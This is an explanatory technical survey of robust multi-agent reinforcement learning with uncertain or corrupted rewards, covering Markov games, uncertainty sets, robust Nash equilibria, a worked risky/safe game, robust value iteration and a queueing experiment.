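# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning under perturbed rewards: the methods and how they compare

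## Markov games and the ways a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with errors in the model that the agents learn from, including errors in the rewards. A reward can be wrong because a simulator leaves something out, a sensor misreads, or someone has altered a file. Agents that pursue such a reward competently may still behave in ways that serve them badly.

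### The standard model

Most of this literature uses Markov games, in which several agents act at once in a shared state and each receives its own reward. The current state $s$ and the actions of all the agents together, written $\mathbf a$, determine the probability of each next state $s'$. A Markov game consists of $N$ agents, a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a reward function $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$ for each agent $i$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

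Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the example of self-driving cars sharing city roads. Each car chooses its own actions, and none knows the other cars' rewards perfectly. In a simple case with two cars at a junction, the state is their positions and speeds, and each car can go on or give way. A car's reward counts its progress and subtracts a large amount for a collision. The transition probabilities describe where both cars are likely to be a second later.

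An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ is its rule giving the probability of each action in each state. If all the agents follow their policies, together written $\pi$, agent $i$ can expect the discounted return

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Some papers use a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, which changes the formulas but not the ideas.

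The value function $V_i^\pi(s)$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect when play starts from state $s$. The Q-function $Q_i^\pi(s,\mathbf a)$ is the return it can expect when the agents first take the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on. Each determines the other:

$$Q_i^\pi(s,\mathbf a)=R_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_i^\pi(s'),\qquad V_i^\pi(s)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,Q_i^\pi(s,\mathbf a).$$

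An agent on its own could simply look for the policy with the highest return. With two cars that instruction is incomplete, because the best way to drive depends on how the other car drives. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies $\pi^*$ in which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

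where $-i$ means all agents except $i$. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies falls short of this. For each agent, take what it could gain by switching to its best reply, then add up those gains. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, so many papers settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no agent gains by committing beforehand to a policy of its own. A traffic light, for example, coordinates two cars in a way that independent policies could not, and neither driver would do better by deciding in advance to ignore it. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, note that linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is hard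 even for two players and a single table of payoffs, unless the game is zero-sum.

### Where the wrong numbers come in

Everything above assumes the reward is correct. If it is wrong, the choice of method depends on where the error entered, because a method that works for one kind of error can do harm with another.

Sometimes agents learn from a clean, consistent reward that differs from the one they receive in use. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward misspecification and attribute it to limited data, human biases, modelling errors and changed circumstances. Zhang and colleagues studied the problem because policies for autonomous racing cars learned in simulation often do poorly in practice.

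Even a small difference can matter. In an example by Shi and colleagues, a fisherman faces law enforcement, and the game's state records how many times the fisherman has been punished. At the hundredth punishment, the fisherman loses the fishing licence. When the environment's single parameter is 0.049, the equilibrium policies lead to a revoked licence, and when it is 0.051, they lead to no punishment. This parameter affects the transitions, but Shi and colleagues point out that agents can be uncertain about rewards in the same way. More training data from the simulator would not help, because it would only describe the simulator better. A good policy still earns a decent return under the least favourable reward the agent thinks possible, when the other agents are protecting themselves in the same way.

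With noise during training, the true reward is the same in training and in use, but the learner never sees it directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) gives single-agent examples: heat and light affect a robot's sensors, human instructors disagree about what deserves praise, or an adversary reverses the signal. It describes the noise with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the learner sees reward $k$ when the true reward is $j$. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a two-valued version of this model to several agents, each with its own noisy reward.

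If the errors average to zero, collecting more samples is enough, because the mean of many observations approaches the true reward. Biased noise is harder to handle. Suppose an action truly earns 10 but a faulty sensor reports 6 four times out of five. The observed average is 6.8, so another action that reliably earns 7 looks better. Biased noise is less harmful when there are only two reward levels. If it turns high into low with probability $e_+$ and low into high with probability $e_-$, it multiplies the difference between their averages by $1-e_+-e_-$, so the order survives as long as the two probabilities add up to less than one. With more levels, the order is not guaranteed to survive, and *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) includes noise models that change which policy is optimal.

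Under training noise, a good policy does well on the true reward, so the agent should work out how the sensor changes the reward and correct for it. Planning for the worst case would be a mistake. An agent that planned for the lowest reward it had observed would value the first action at 6 and choose the one worth 7 instead. Correcting for the noise requires some assumption about it. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, without any such assumption, every agent can be misled.

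In the remaining case, an adversary has changed some entries in a fixed dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker inspect all $m$ samples and alter up to $\epsilon m$ of them in any way, where the corruption level $\epsilon$ is below one half. The samples record which of two stretches of play each agent prefers, and the learner must infer the rewards from those preferences. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by mostly the same group, an adversary modifies recorded play between two opponents.

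Unlike noise, this involves an attacker who chooses which samples to change after seeing them, so no fixed table of probabilities describes the result. Averaging gives little protection. If an action earns 10 in each of 100 records and an attacker changes five of those rewards to −190, the mean drops to zero. A good policy in this setting has a small Nash gap under the true rewards, even though the learner worked from altered ones. The smallest achievable gap also depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the policies the learner must evaluate. To check an equilibrium, the learner needs records of equilibrium play and of what happens when one agent departs from it.

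### Planning for a set of rewards

For a reward that may differ at deployment, the standard tool is an uncertainty set. The agent starts from a nominal reward $r_i^*$, its best single estimate, and lists the reward functions that it treats as possible around that estimate. It attaches no probabilities to them. The robust value of a set of policies is then the return under the worst member of the list:

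$$\bar V_i^{\pi}(s)=\min_{r_i\in\,\mathcal U_i} V_i^{\pi}(s;\,r_i).$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. Such equilibria exist under mild conditions on the uncertainty set.

Most papers require the uncertainty set to be rectangular, which lets an agent find the worst case one state at a time and so calculate step by step. If a single unknown, such as the price of fuel, shifted the rewards at every junction in town together, the agent could not plan for one junction without keeping track of what it had assumed at the others. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) defines two versions of rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, the errors in one state place no restriction on the errors in another, but the errors for different joint actions within a state may depend on each other. For instance, their total size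 may be capped, so that a large error in one entry leaves less room for error in the rest. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, every combination of state and joint action has its own separate range. Both versions add some pessimism when the real errors move together, because the set then includes combinations that could never occur.

Zhang and colleagues describe the minimum in the formula as the choice of an additional player called nature. For each agent separately, nature picks the worst reward in that agent's uncertainty set, so a game of $n$ agents becomes a game of $2n$ players. Suppose one agent stands to win a stake of between 0.5 and 1.5 from another. The first agent plans for a gain of 0.5 and the second for a loss of 1.5, although the stake cannot have both values. The worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero, and McMahan and colleagues prove that robust versions of two-player zero-sum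 games can be as hard to solve as general games.

### A game in which caution changes the answer

A small game shows how these reward errors affect behaviour. It has a single state, in which two agents each choose once between a risky and a safe action. For the two cars, the risky action might be driving briskly with short gaps, and the safe one hanging back. The game is symmetric, so one agent's rewards also give the other's.

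| This agent / the other agent | Nominal reward and possible error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Risky / risky | 10 ± 6 | 4 |
| Risky / safe | 8 ± 5 | 3 |
| Safe / risky | 7 ± 1 | 6 |
| Safe / safe | 6 ± 1 | 5 |

Under the nominal rewards, risky is better whatever the other agent does. It earns 10 rather than 7 if the other agent plays risky, and 8 rather than 6 if the other plays safe. Both agents therefore play risky and earn 10 each. The result changes if each agent plans for the worst case. The errors are independent, so the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, and in the worst case every reward is at the bottom of its range. Safe then earns 6 rather than 4 against a risky partner and 5 rather than 3 against a safe one, so both agents play safe in the robust Nash equilibrium.

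That equilibrium guarantees each agent 5, while playing risky together guarantees 4. If the nominal rewards are correct, however, each agent earns 6 when it could have earned 10. This loss of 4 is the price of robustness, which is the return given up under the nominal reward for protection against worse ones. The term comes from *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004), which is about linear optimisation. There, a planner accepts a solution that is suboptimal for the nominal data so that it stays usable when the data change. Bertsimas and Sim looked for ways to reduce the loss by adjusting how conservative the solution is.

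In a game, one agent's caution also lowers the other agents' rewards. If only one of the two agents becomes cautious, its nominal reward falls from 10 to 7, and its partner's falls from 10 to 8 even though the partner has changed nothing. If the partner becomes cautious too, the first agent's nominal reward falls from 7 to 6, and its guarantee falls from 6 to 5.

The agents' worst-case rewards depend on how large they believe the errors to be. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) studies equilibria on a scale of uncertainty from zero (none) to one (the maximum). Shrinking all the errors in the risky/safe game by the same factor gives the following worst-case rewards.

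| Share of the full error | Both risky | Alone risky | Alone safe | Both safe | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Both risky |
| 0.55 | 6.7 | 5.25 | 6.45 | 5.45 | Both risky or both safe |
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | Both safe |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Both safe |

Caution makes no difference below half of the full error. Between 0.5 and 0.6 of the full error, each agent does best to copy the other. At 0.55, an agent does better playing risky if it expects its partner to play risky more than about 44% of the time.

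In the row for 0.7, safe is the better reply to anything the other agent plays, yet both agents would have a higher guarantee if both played risky (5.8 against 5.3). The game is a prisoner's dilemma for every share between 0.6 and 0.8. Over that range, the robust equilibrium does worse than the nominal one on both the nominal and the worst-case rewards. A robust equilibrium protects each agent against nature given what the others do, but it does not necessarily give the group the best guarantee available.

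The same arithmetic measures how pessimistic worst-case planning is. Suppose an agent assigns probability $p$ to the worst case and $1-p$ to the nominal rewards. Its expected rewards are then those of the game with a fraction $p$ of the full error. The safe action becomes the better choice against every partner only when $p$ exceeds 0.6. An agent that considers errors in either direction equally likely has no reason to switch from the risky action unless it dislikes variance.

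*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in the stag hunt, where hunting stag gives a high reward only if the partner joins in, while hunting hare gives a modest reward regardless. An agent that plans for the worst partner always hunts hare, so two such agents each earn less than they would by hunting stag together. Under a Gaussian approximation, the paper shows that the milder approach of penalising the variance of returns also discourages cooperation, by raising the level of trust an agent needs before it will hunt stag. The uncertainty is about the partner's behaviour, not the rewards, so the result does not directly apply to perturbed rewards. But as in the risky/safe game, the action with the highest possible reward also has the widest spread of rewards.

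### When every error is the same size

If the nominal rewards stay the same but every entry can be wrong by up to 3, the worst-case rewards are 7 for both risky, 5 for risky alone, 4 for safe alone and 3 for both safe. Risky still beats safe by 3 when the other agent plays risky and by 2 when it plays safe, the same margins as under the nominal rewards. Both agents therefore play risky, as they would if they ignored the uncertainty.

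A formula from McMahan and colleagues explains why. For a game with one state, they write robust value as nominal value minus a penalty:

$$\bar V_i^{\pi}=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,r_i^*(\mathbf a)\;-\;\max_{x\in\mathcal R_i}\Big(-\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)\,x(\mathbf a)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal R_i$ is the set of possible errors. The second term is the most that nature can take away from agent $i$ under the policies $\pi$. If the errors are independent and the one for joint action $\mathbf a$ is at most $c_i(\mathbf a)$ in size, the penalty is the average $\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a)c_i(\mathbf a)$. Set all the $c_i(\mathbf a)$ to the same $c$ and the penalty is $c$ for every policy, because probabilities add up to one. Subtracting a constant from everything cannot change which policy is best.

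In a Markov game that never ends, the same loss recurs at each step, so every policy loses a total of $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 30 for an error of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Liu and colleagues give a more general version for a single agent. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, shifts the return of every policy by the same constant and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The equal error is the special case where $\Phi$ is the constant $c/(1-\gamma)$. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent in a Markov game faces a single-agent problem, so the result holds for best responses and therefore for equilibria.

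Liu and colleagues point out that an uncertainty set can contain many rewards that look different but rank all policies the same way, so an algorithm that looks for the worst reward may waste computation searching among them. In their smallest example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice of action.

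Robustness therefore changes behaviour only when errors differ between actions or are linked across them. If the errors are independent and the game has one state, they must differ between the agent's own actions. Suppose the error in the risky/safe game were 6 whenever the partner plays risky and 1 whenever it plays safe. The agent's worst-case reward would then be 4 for risky and 1 for safe if the partner plays risky, and 7 for risky and 5 for safe if the partner plays safe. Risky is still better in both cases, because the agent's action doesn't affect how uncertain its reward is.

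In a game with several states, errors can also matter because they differ between states. Suppose a car's rewards are uncertain on one road and well known on another, with the same error for every manoeuvre on a given road. Caution can change which road the car takes, but not how it chooses among manoeuvres that leave it on the same road. Errors also differ between states in games that can end early, because the state after the end carries no error. An error of 3 at every step therefore counts against policies that keep the game going.

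Linked errors have a different effect, and can make it worthwhile for an agent to randomise between actions. If a designer gives every reward the same independent margin of error, perhaps for lack of better information, the computation will be harder but will produce the same policies as the nominal rewards.

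## Robust value iteration when the game is known

The risky/safe game is small enough to solve by hand, but larger games need an algorithm. The easiest case is when the agents already know the states, transition probabilities, nominal rewards and uncertainty sets, so they can compute a solution without learning from experience. The theory began with games in which each player acts once.

### One-shot games with uncertain payoffs

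*Robust Game Theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) studies one-shot games in which the players know only a set that contains the true payoffs. In its solution, the robust Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The players are cautious only about the payoffs and do not assume that their opponents want to harm them.

Economists already had two other ways to handle unknown payoffs. One is Bayesian equilibrium, which goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. Players assign probabilities to the possible payoffs and maximise their expected payoff. In the risky/safe game, a player's choice then depends on how likely they think the worst case is. Someone has to supply these probabilities, and if they are wrong, the resulting choice may be wrong too.

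An ex post equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium under every possible payoff, so it requires no probabilities, and no player would want to switch after learning the true payoffs. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* traces the idea to Holmström and Myerson (1983) and calls it very conservative. Many games, including the risky/safe game, have no such equilibrium. If the partner plays risky, playing risky earns between 4 and 16 and playing safe earns between 6 and 8, so either could turn out better. The same is true if the partner plays safe. Any ex post equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium, because a strategy that is best under every payoff also has the best worst case. But a robust equilibrium need not be ex post, since two agents that both play safe may regret it once they learn the payoffs.

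Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that every finite game with a bounded uncertainty set has a robust equilibrium. The proof resembles Nash's, except that each player's worst-case expected payoff is concave in its own probabilities, whereas the expected payoff in an ordinary game is linear. The worst case is concave because it is the lowest of many linear functions, so a mixture of two strategies guarantees at least the weighted average of what each guarantees alone. Any mixture of two best replies is therefore also a best reply. Because the payoffs are bounded, a small change in anyone's strategy changes the worst case only slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that the players have a combination of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, which is an equilibrium.

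Concavity also means that a mixture of actions can be better than every action in it, which cannot happen in an ordinary game. Suppose an agent knows that one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, but not which is which. Either action alone guarantees 0, while choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected 0.5, so the mixture is the best choice. When the errors in different actions' rewards are linked in this way, an algorithm cannot find the best policy by comparing actions one at a time.

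Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, extend the model to a broader class of payoff functions and relate robust equilibria to approximate Nash equilibria of the nominal game, in which a player can gain by deviating but only up to a fixed amount. A limit on that amount follows from writing robust value as nominal value minus a penalty. Let $C_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s penalty under the policies $\pi$. If $\pi$ is a robust equilibrium and the agent's deviation turns it into $\pi'$, the robust value cannot rise, so

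$$J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\ \le\ C_i(\pi')-C_i(\pi).$$

When both agents play safe, an agent that switches to risky raises its nominal reward from 6 to 8. The penalty is 1 when both play safe and 5 for an agent that plays risky alone, so the gain of 2 is within the limit of 5 − 1 = 4.

### The robust Bellman equation

*Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* (Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, 2011) extended this approach to Markov games. In its model, rewards and transition probabilities can both be uncertain, and each state has its own uncertainty set. The true rewards and probabilities may change at every visit to a state, so the agents cannot narrow the set down by watching the game. The agents use stationary policies, which depend only on the current state.

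Suppose the other agents keep their policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed. The most that agent $i$ can guarantee itself from each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$\bar V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{(r_i,P)\in\,\mathcal U(s)}\ \sum_{\mathbf a}\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\bar V_i(s')\Big].$$

The agent picks its action probabilities for the state, nature picks the worst rewards and transitions for those probabilities, and the future counts at its own robust value. (Kardeş and colleagues work with costs, so their version has the minimum and maximum the other way round.)

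If only the rewards are uncertain and each has its own separate range, the worst case is always the bottom of each range. The robust game is then an ordinary Markov game with each agent's lowest rewards, and any method for ordinary games can solve it. The inner minimum is nontrivial to compute only when reward errors are linked or transitions are uncertain, because the worst case then depends on the policy or on the values of later states.

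The equation defines the values in terms of themselves, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. Let $T_i$ be the operation that takes any guess $V$ at the values and returns the right-hand side. For two guesses $V$ and $W$,

$$\max_s\big|(T_iV)(s)-(T_iW)(s)\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s\big|V(s)-W(s)\big|.$$

To see why, suppose the agent plays its best policy under $V$, and nature responds with the rewards and transitions that are worst for that policy under $W$. Evaluated with $V$, the result is at least $(T_iV)(s)$, because other rewards and transitions might be worse for the agent. Evaluated with $W$, it is at most $(T_iW)(s)$, because the agent might have a better policy. The rewards are the same in both evaluations, so subtracting one from the other leaves $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $V$ and $W$. Swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the bound in the other direction.

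An operation that shrinks distances like this is called a contraction. By Banach's theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the operation converges to it from any starting guess. After $k$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. When the opponents' policies are fixed, the agent faces a single-agent robust planning problem, for which Iyengar had proved the same result in 2005.

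Kardeş and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem, this time to prove that an equilibrium exists for all the agents at once. For any joint policy, they calculate each agent's unique robust values against the others, then take the set of all policies that achieve those values. This set is non-empty and convex, and it does not jump when the joint policy changes slightly. Some joint policy must therefore belong to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof requires finitely many agents, states and actions, and uncertainty sets that are closed and bounded. The result holds even if some agents ignore the uncertainty. More recently, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) proved that a robust Nash equilibrium exists in games with a linear structure and possibly infinitely many states. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust coarse correlated equilibrium,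 so the latter exists too.

### Value iteration, step by step

These proofs do not provide a way to find the equilibrium. The obvious algorithm is to apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. When each state and joint action has its own uncertainty set, it runs as follows:

1. Set every agent's value to zero in every state.
2. For each agent, state and joint action, take the worst possible reward and add $\gamma$ times the worst possible expected value of the next state.
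3. Treat these numbers as the payoffs of a one-shot game in each state, and find an equilibrium of that game.
4. Make each agent's expected payoff in that equilibrium its new value for the state.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance.

If the errors for different joint actions in a state are linked, step 2 can't handle each entry separately, and step 3 has to find the worst case for whole policies.

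Suppose the agents play the risky/safe game forever with a discount factor of 0.9. Each round adds the same discounted future value to all four worst-case rewards.

| Round | Future value added | Both risky | Alone risky | Alone safe | Both safe | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 8.55 | 12.55 | 11.55 | 14.55 | 13.55 | 13.55 |
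| 4 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Limit | 45 | 49 | 48 | 51 | 50 | 50 |

Both agents play safe in every round, because adding a constant does not change which action is better. The value after $k$ rounds is $50(1-0.9^k)$, which is within 1 of its limit of 50 after 38 rounds. If the nominal rewards are correct, each agent earns 60 instead of the 100 it would have earned if both had always played risky, so robustness lowers each agent's return by 40.

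Because this game has only one state, a stationary policy cannot react to what the partner did before, which can lower the reward the agents are guaranteed. With 0.7 of the full error, both agents play safe in the only stationary equilibrium, which guarantees each of them 5.3 per step, or 53 in total. Suppose each agent plays risky until the other plays safe, then plays safe forever. While both play risky, each is guaranteed 5.8 per step, or 58 in total. An agent that switches to safe gets 6.3 once and 5.3 per step from then on, or 54 in total, so neither agent gains by switching. Value iteration over stationary policies cannot find this equilibrium. Kardeş and colleagues left open whether agents lose anything by using stationary policies in robust games.

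### Why convergence can fail when all agents update together

In the risky/safe game, value iteration converges because safe is the better action in every round. The contraction argument requires fixed opponents, so it does not guarantee convergence in general. For a single agent, step 3 is a maximisation, so if no entry changes by more than some amount, the maximum cannot change by more than that amount.

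A small change in a game's payoff entries can cause a large change in its equilibrium payoff. For example, if the algorithm always selects the equilibrium that is better for both agents in the risky/safe game, then at 0.599 of the full error both play risky and the worst-case reward is 6.41. At 0.601, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe, and the worst-case reward is 5.40. No entry changes by more than 0.012, but the equilibrium payoff drops by about 1. In a game with several states, the entries include the values of later states, which change in every round. A sudden change like this can therefore happen in the middle of the calculation and undo the progress of earlier rounds.

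Having several equilibria can also keep value iteration from converging. At 0.55 of the full error, the agents can both play risky, which is worth 67 over an infinite game, or both play safe, which is worth 54.5. An algorithm that alternated between these equilibria each round would end up switching between values of about 61.1 and 60.4, neither of which belongs to a stationary equilibrium in which both agents always choose the same action. Skipping the equilibrium step and having each agent respond to the other's last policy does not guarantee convergence either. If one agent starts by playing risky and the other safe, each copies the other and they swap roles forever.

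These problems do not arise in two-player zero-sum games without uncertainty. All equilibria of a one-shot zero-sum game have the same value, and changing the payoffs changes that value by no more than the largest change to any single payoff. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley used these properties to find equilibria of zero-sum Markov games, but robust planning loses this advantage.

### How a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum

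Let player 1's return be $V_P^\pi$ when the transitions are $P$, and let player 2's be $-V_P^\pi$. For given policies, player 1 plans for $\min_P V_P^\pi$. Player 2 plans for $\min_P(-V_P^\pi)$, which equals $-\max_P V_P^\pi$. Their robust values add up to

$$\min_P V_P^\pi-\max_P V_P^\pi,$$

which is negative whenever the uncertainty affects the return. Each player assumes a model that would be the best possible one for its opponent, and the two assumptions cannot both be true. The same happens with uncertain rewards, as with the stake that one player values at 0.5 and the other at 1.5.

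Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, spell out the consequence. In an ordinary zero-sum game, it makes no difference whether player 1 maximises before or after player 2 minimises, and the result is the value of the game. In the robust game, the two orders come with different worst cases:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\min_P V_P^\pi\ \neq\ \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}\max_P V_P^\pi\quad\text{in general.}$$

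The two sides need not match, so the players do not share a single value, and standard methods for zero-sum games do not find a robust equilibrium.

A player that only wants a guarantee can still calculate the left-hand side by treating its opponent and nature as one adversary. This makes the problem zero-sum, and its value iteration is a contraction. But the guarantee may be lower than what the player could count on in a robust equilibrium, where the opponent is assumed to be protecting itself rather than trying to hurt the player.

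### Solving for the equilibrium directly

Instead of iterating, Kardeş and colleagues write the conditions for an equilibrium as a single system of equations and inequalities. They do this for uncertain transitions and say that a similar approach covers uncertain rewards. The uncertainty set has to be a polytope, meaning a bounded set described by linear inequalities. For a given policy, finding nature's worst choice in a state is then a linear program:

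$$\min_{p}\ \gamma\,z^{\top}p\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ap\ge b,\quad Qp=\mathbf 1,\quad p\ge 0.$$

Here $p$ lists the transition probabilities out of the state, and $z$ lists the products $\pi(\mathbf a\mid s)\,V_i(s')$. The inequalities $Ap\ge b$ describe the polytope, and $Qp=\mathbf 1$ makes the probabilities for each joint action add up to one. Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual is a maximisation with the same optimal value:

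$$\max_{m\ge 0,\;n}\ b^{\top}m+\mathbf 1^{\top}n\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\top}m+Q^{\top}n\le\gamma z.$$

Replacing nature's minimum with its dual turns the agent's max-min problem into a single maximisation over its own policy and the extra variables $m$ and $n$. When the other agents' policies and the future values are fixed, this is still a linear program, and standard conditions identify its solutions.

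The full system collects those conditions for every agent and every state. The policies and values are now all unknown and are multiplied together, so the system is linear in each unknown separately but not in all of them jointly. Kardeş and colleagues prove that its solutions are exactly the robust equilibria in stationary policies. A solution also contains the transition probabilities that each agent guards against. Such systems are hard to solve in general, but a general-purpose solver solved a two-player game with about 30 states in under four minutes.

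### The queueing experiment

In that game, a router in a computer network admits packets of data to a server, and a service provider sets the server's speed. The state is the number of packets in the system, up to 30. In each state, the router chooses between admitting a packet every 10 seconds and every 25 seconds, and the provider chooses between serving one every 11 seconds and every 20 seconds. The router pays the provider an amount that depends on both chosen rates and grows with the queue, and the provider pays the router an amount that depends on both rates. Every payment goes from one player to the other, so the game is zero-sum. The discount factor is 0.95.

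Both players know all the payments exactly but don't know how fast the server will work, so the experiment perturbs the transitions, not the rewards. Kardeş and colleagues let the actual service time vary around the chosen one, within intervals 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds wide. The ordinary equilibrium was sensitive to this variation. When they drew three sets of service times from the 10-second intervals and solved the game for each, the provider's equilibrium policies differed markedly.

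For each width, they then ran 300 simulations with both players using the ordinary equilibrium policies and 300 with both using the robust ones. At every visit to a state, the simulation drew a new service time from the interval, sampling uniformly over service rate. The table gives the router's net discounted payments to the provider, starting from an empty queue.

| Interval width | Mean, ordinary | Mean, robust | Standard deviation, ordinary | Standard deviation, robust | Reduction |
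|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1,194 | 1,192 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 1.9% |
| 6 s | 1,196 | 1,196 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 2.6% |
| 10 s | 1,194 | 1,193 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 10.6% |
| 14 s | 1,194 | 1,193 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 13.7% |
| 18 s | 1,192 | 1,192 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 5.8% |

The means are nearly equal, so robustness barely worsened the average result here, and the results varied less. Kardeş and colleagues suggest that the reduction may be smaller at the widest interval because the policies are overly conservative.

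The evidence for lower variability is weaker than it looks in the table. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 300 runs is uncertain by about 4%, and the difference between two of them by about 6%. The reductions at 2, 6 and 18 seconds are within that 6% margin. Those at 10 and 14 seconds are about twice the margin or more, so they are more likely to be real. The simulations also drew service times at random from the whole interval, while the robust policies are designed for the worst case. Because both players always switched policies together, the experiment does not show how a cautious player performs against one that ignores the uncertainty.

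The two players' expectations diverge as the intervals widen. The router plans for slower service and longer queues, and admits fewer packets. The provider plans for faster service, because shorter queues reduce its income. With 2-second intervals, the provider expects to receive at least 1,185.3 and the router expects to pay at most 1,192.2, a gap of 6.9. With 18-second intervals, these figures are 1,168.8 and 1,232.9, a gap of 64.1.

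These guarantees apply to averages, so a single run can fall short of them. The provider did better than its guarantee in 65% of runs with the narrowest intervals and in 99% with the widest, where the guarantee was much lower.

### Long-run average reward

Some systems, such as warehouses and communication networks, run for so long that discounting gives too little weight to the distant future. Roch and Wang therefore study the average reward per step. The rewards are known and the transitions are uncertain, so agent $i$ wants to maximise

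$$g_i^\pi=\min_P\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac1n\,\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big].$$

The contraction argument fails without a discount factor below one. Some average-reward games have no stationary equilibrium, even without uncertainty. Roch and Wang also construct a robust zero-sum game intended to have none, but they score player 2 by the negative of player 1's worst case. Their definition of equilibrium requires each player to use its own worst case. Scored that way, the game has an equilibrium in which both players choose each of their two actions half the time. Roch and Wang are still right that some robust average-reward games have no stationary equilibrium, because a game without uncertainty is a robust game whose uncertainty set has only one member.

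To rule out such cases, they assume that the game is irreducible: under any policies and any transitions in the uncertainty set, play can eventually get from every state to every other. The average reward then does not depend on where play starts. It satisfies a robust Bellman equation in which $h_i(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to start from state $s$ than from other states:

$$g_i+h_i(s)=\max_{a_i}\ \sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,\mathbf a)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,h_i(s')\Big].$$

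Roch and Wang prove that this equation has a solution, which is unique up to adding the same constant to $h_i$ in every state. They use this to prove that a stationary robust equilibrium exists, and extend the existence result to some games that are not irreducible.

Their algorithm, robust Nash-Iteration, follows the five steps of value iteration without the discount factor. The values now grow forever, so the algorithm stops when, for each agent, the value rises by the same amount in every state. That amount is the agent's average reward. In the risky/safe game with worst-case rewards, the values go 5, 10, 15 and so on, which gives an average of 5.

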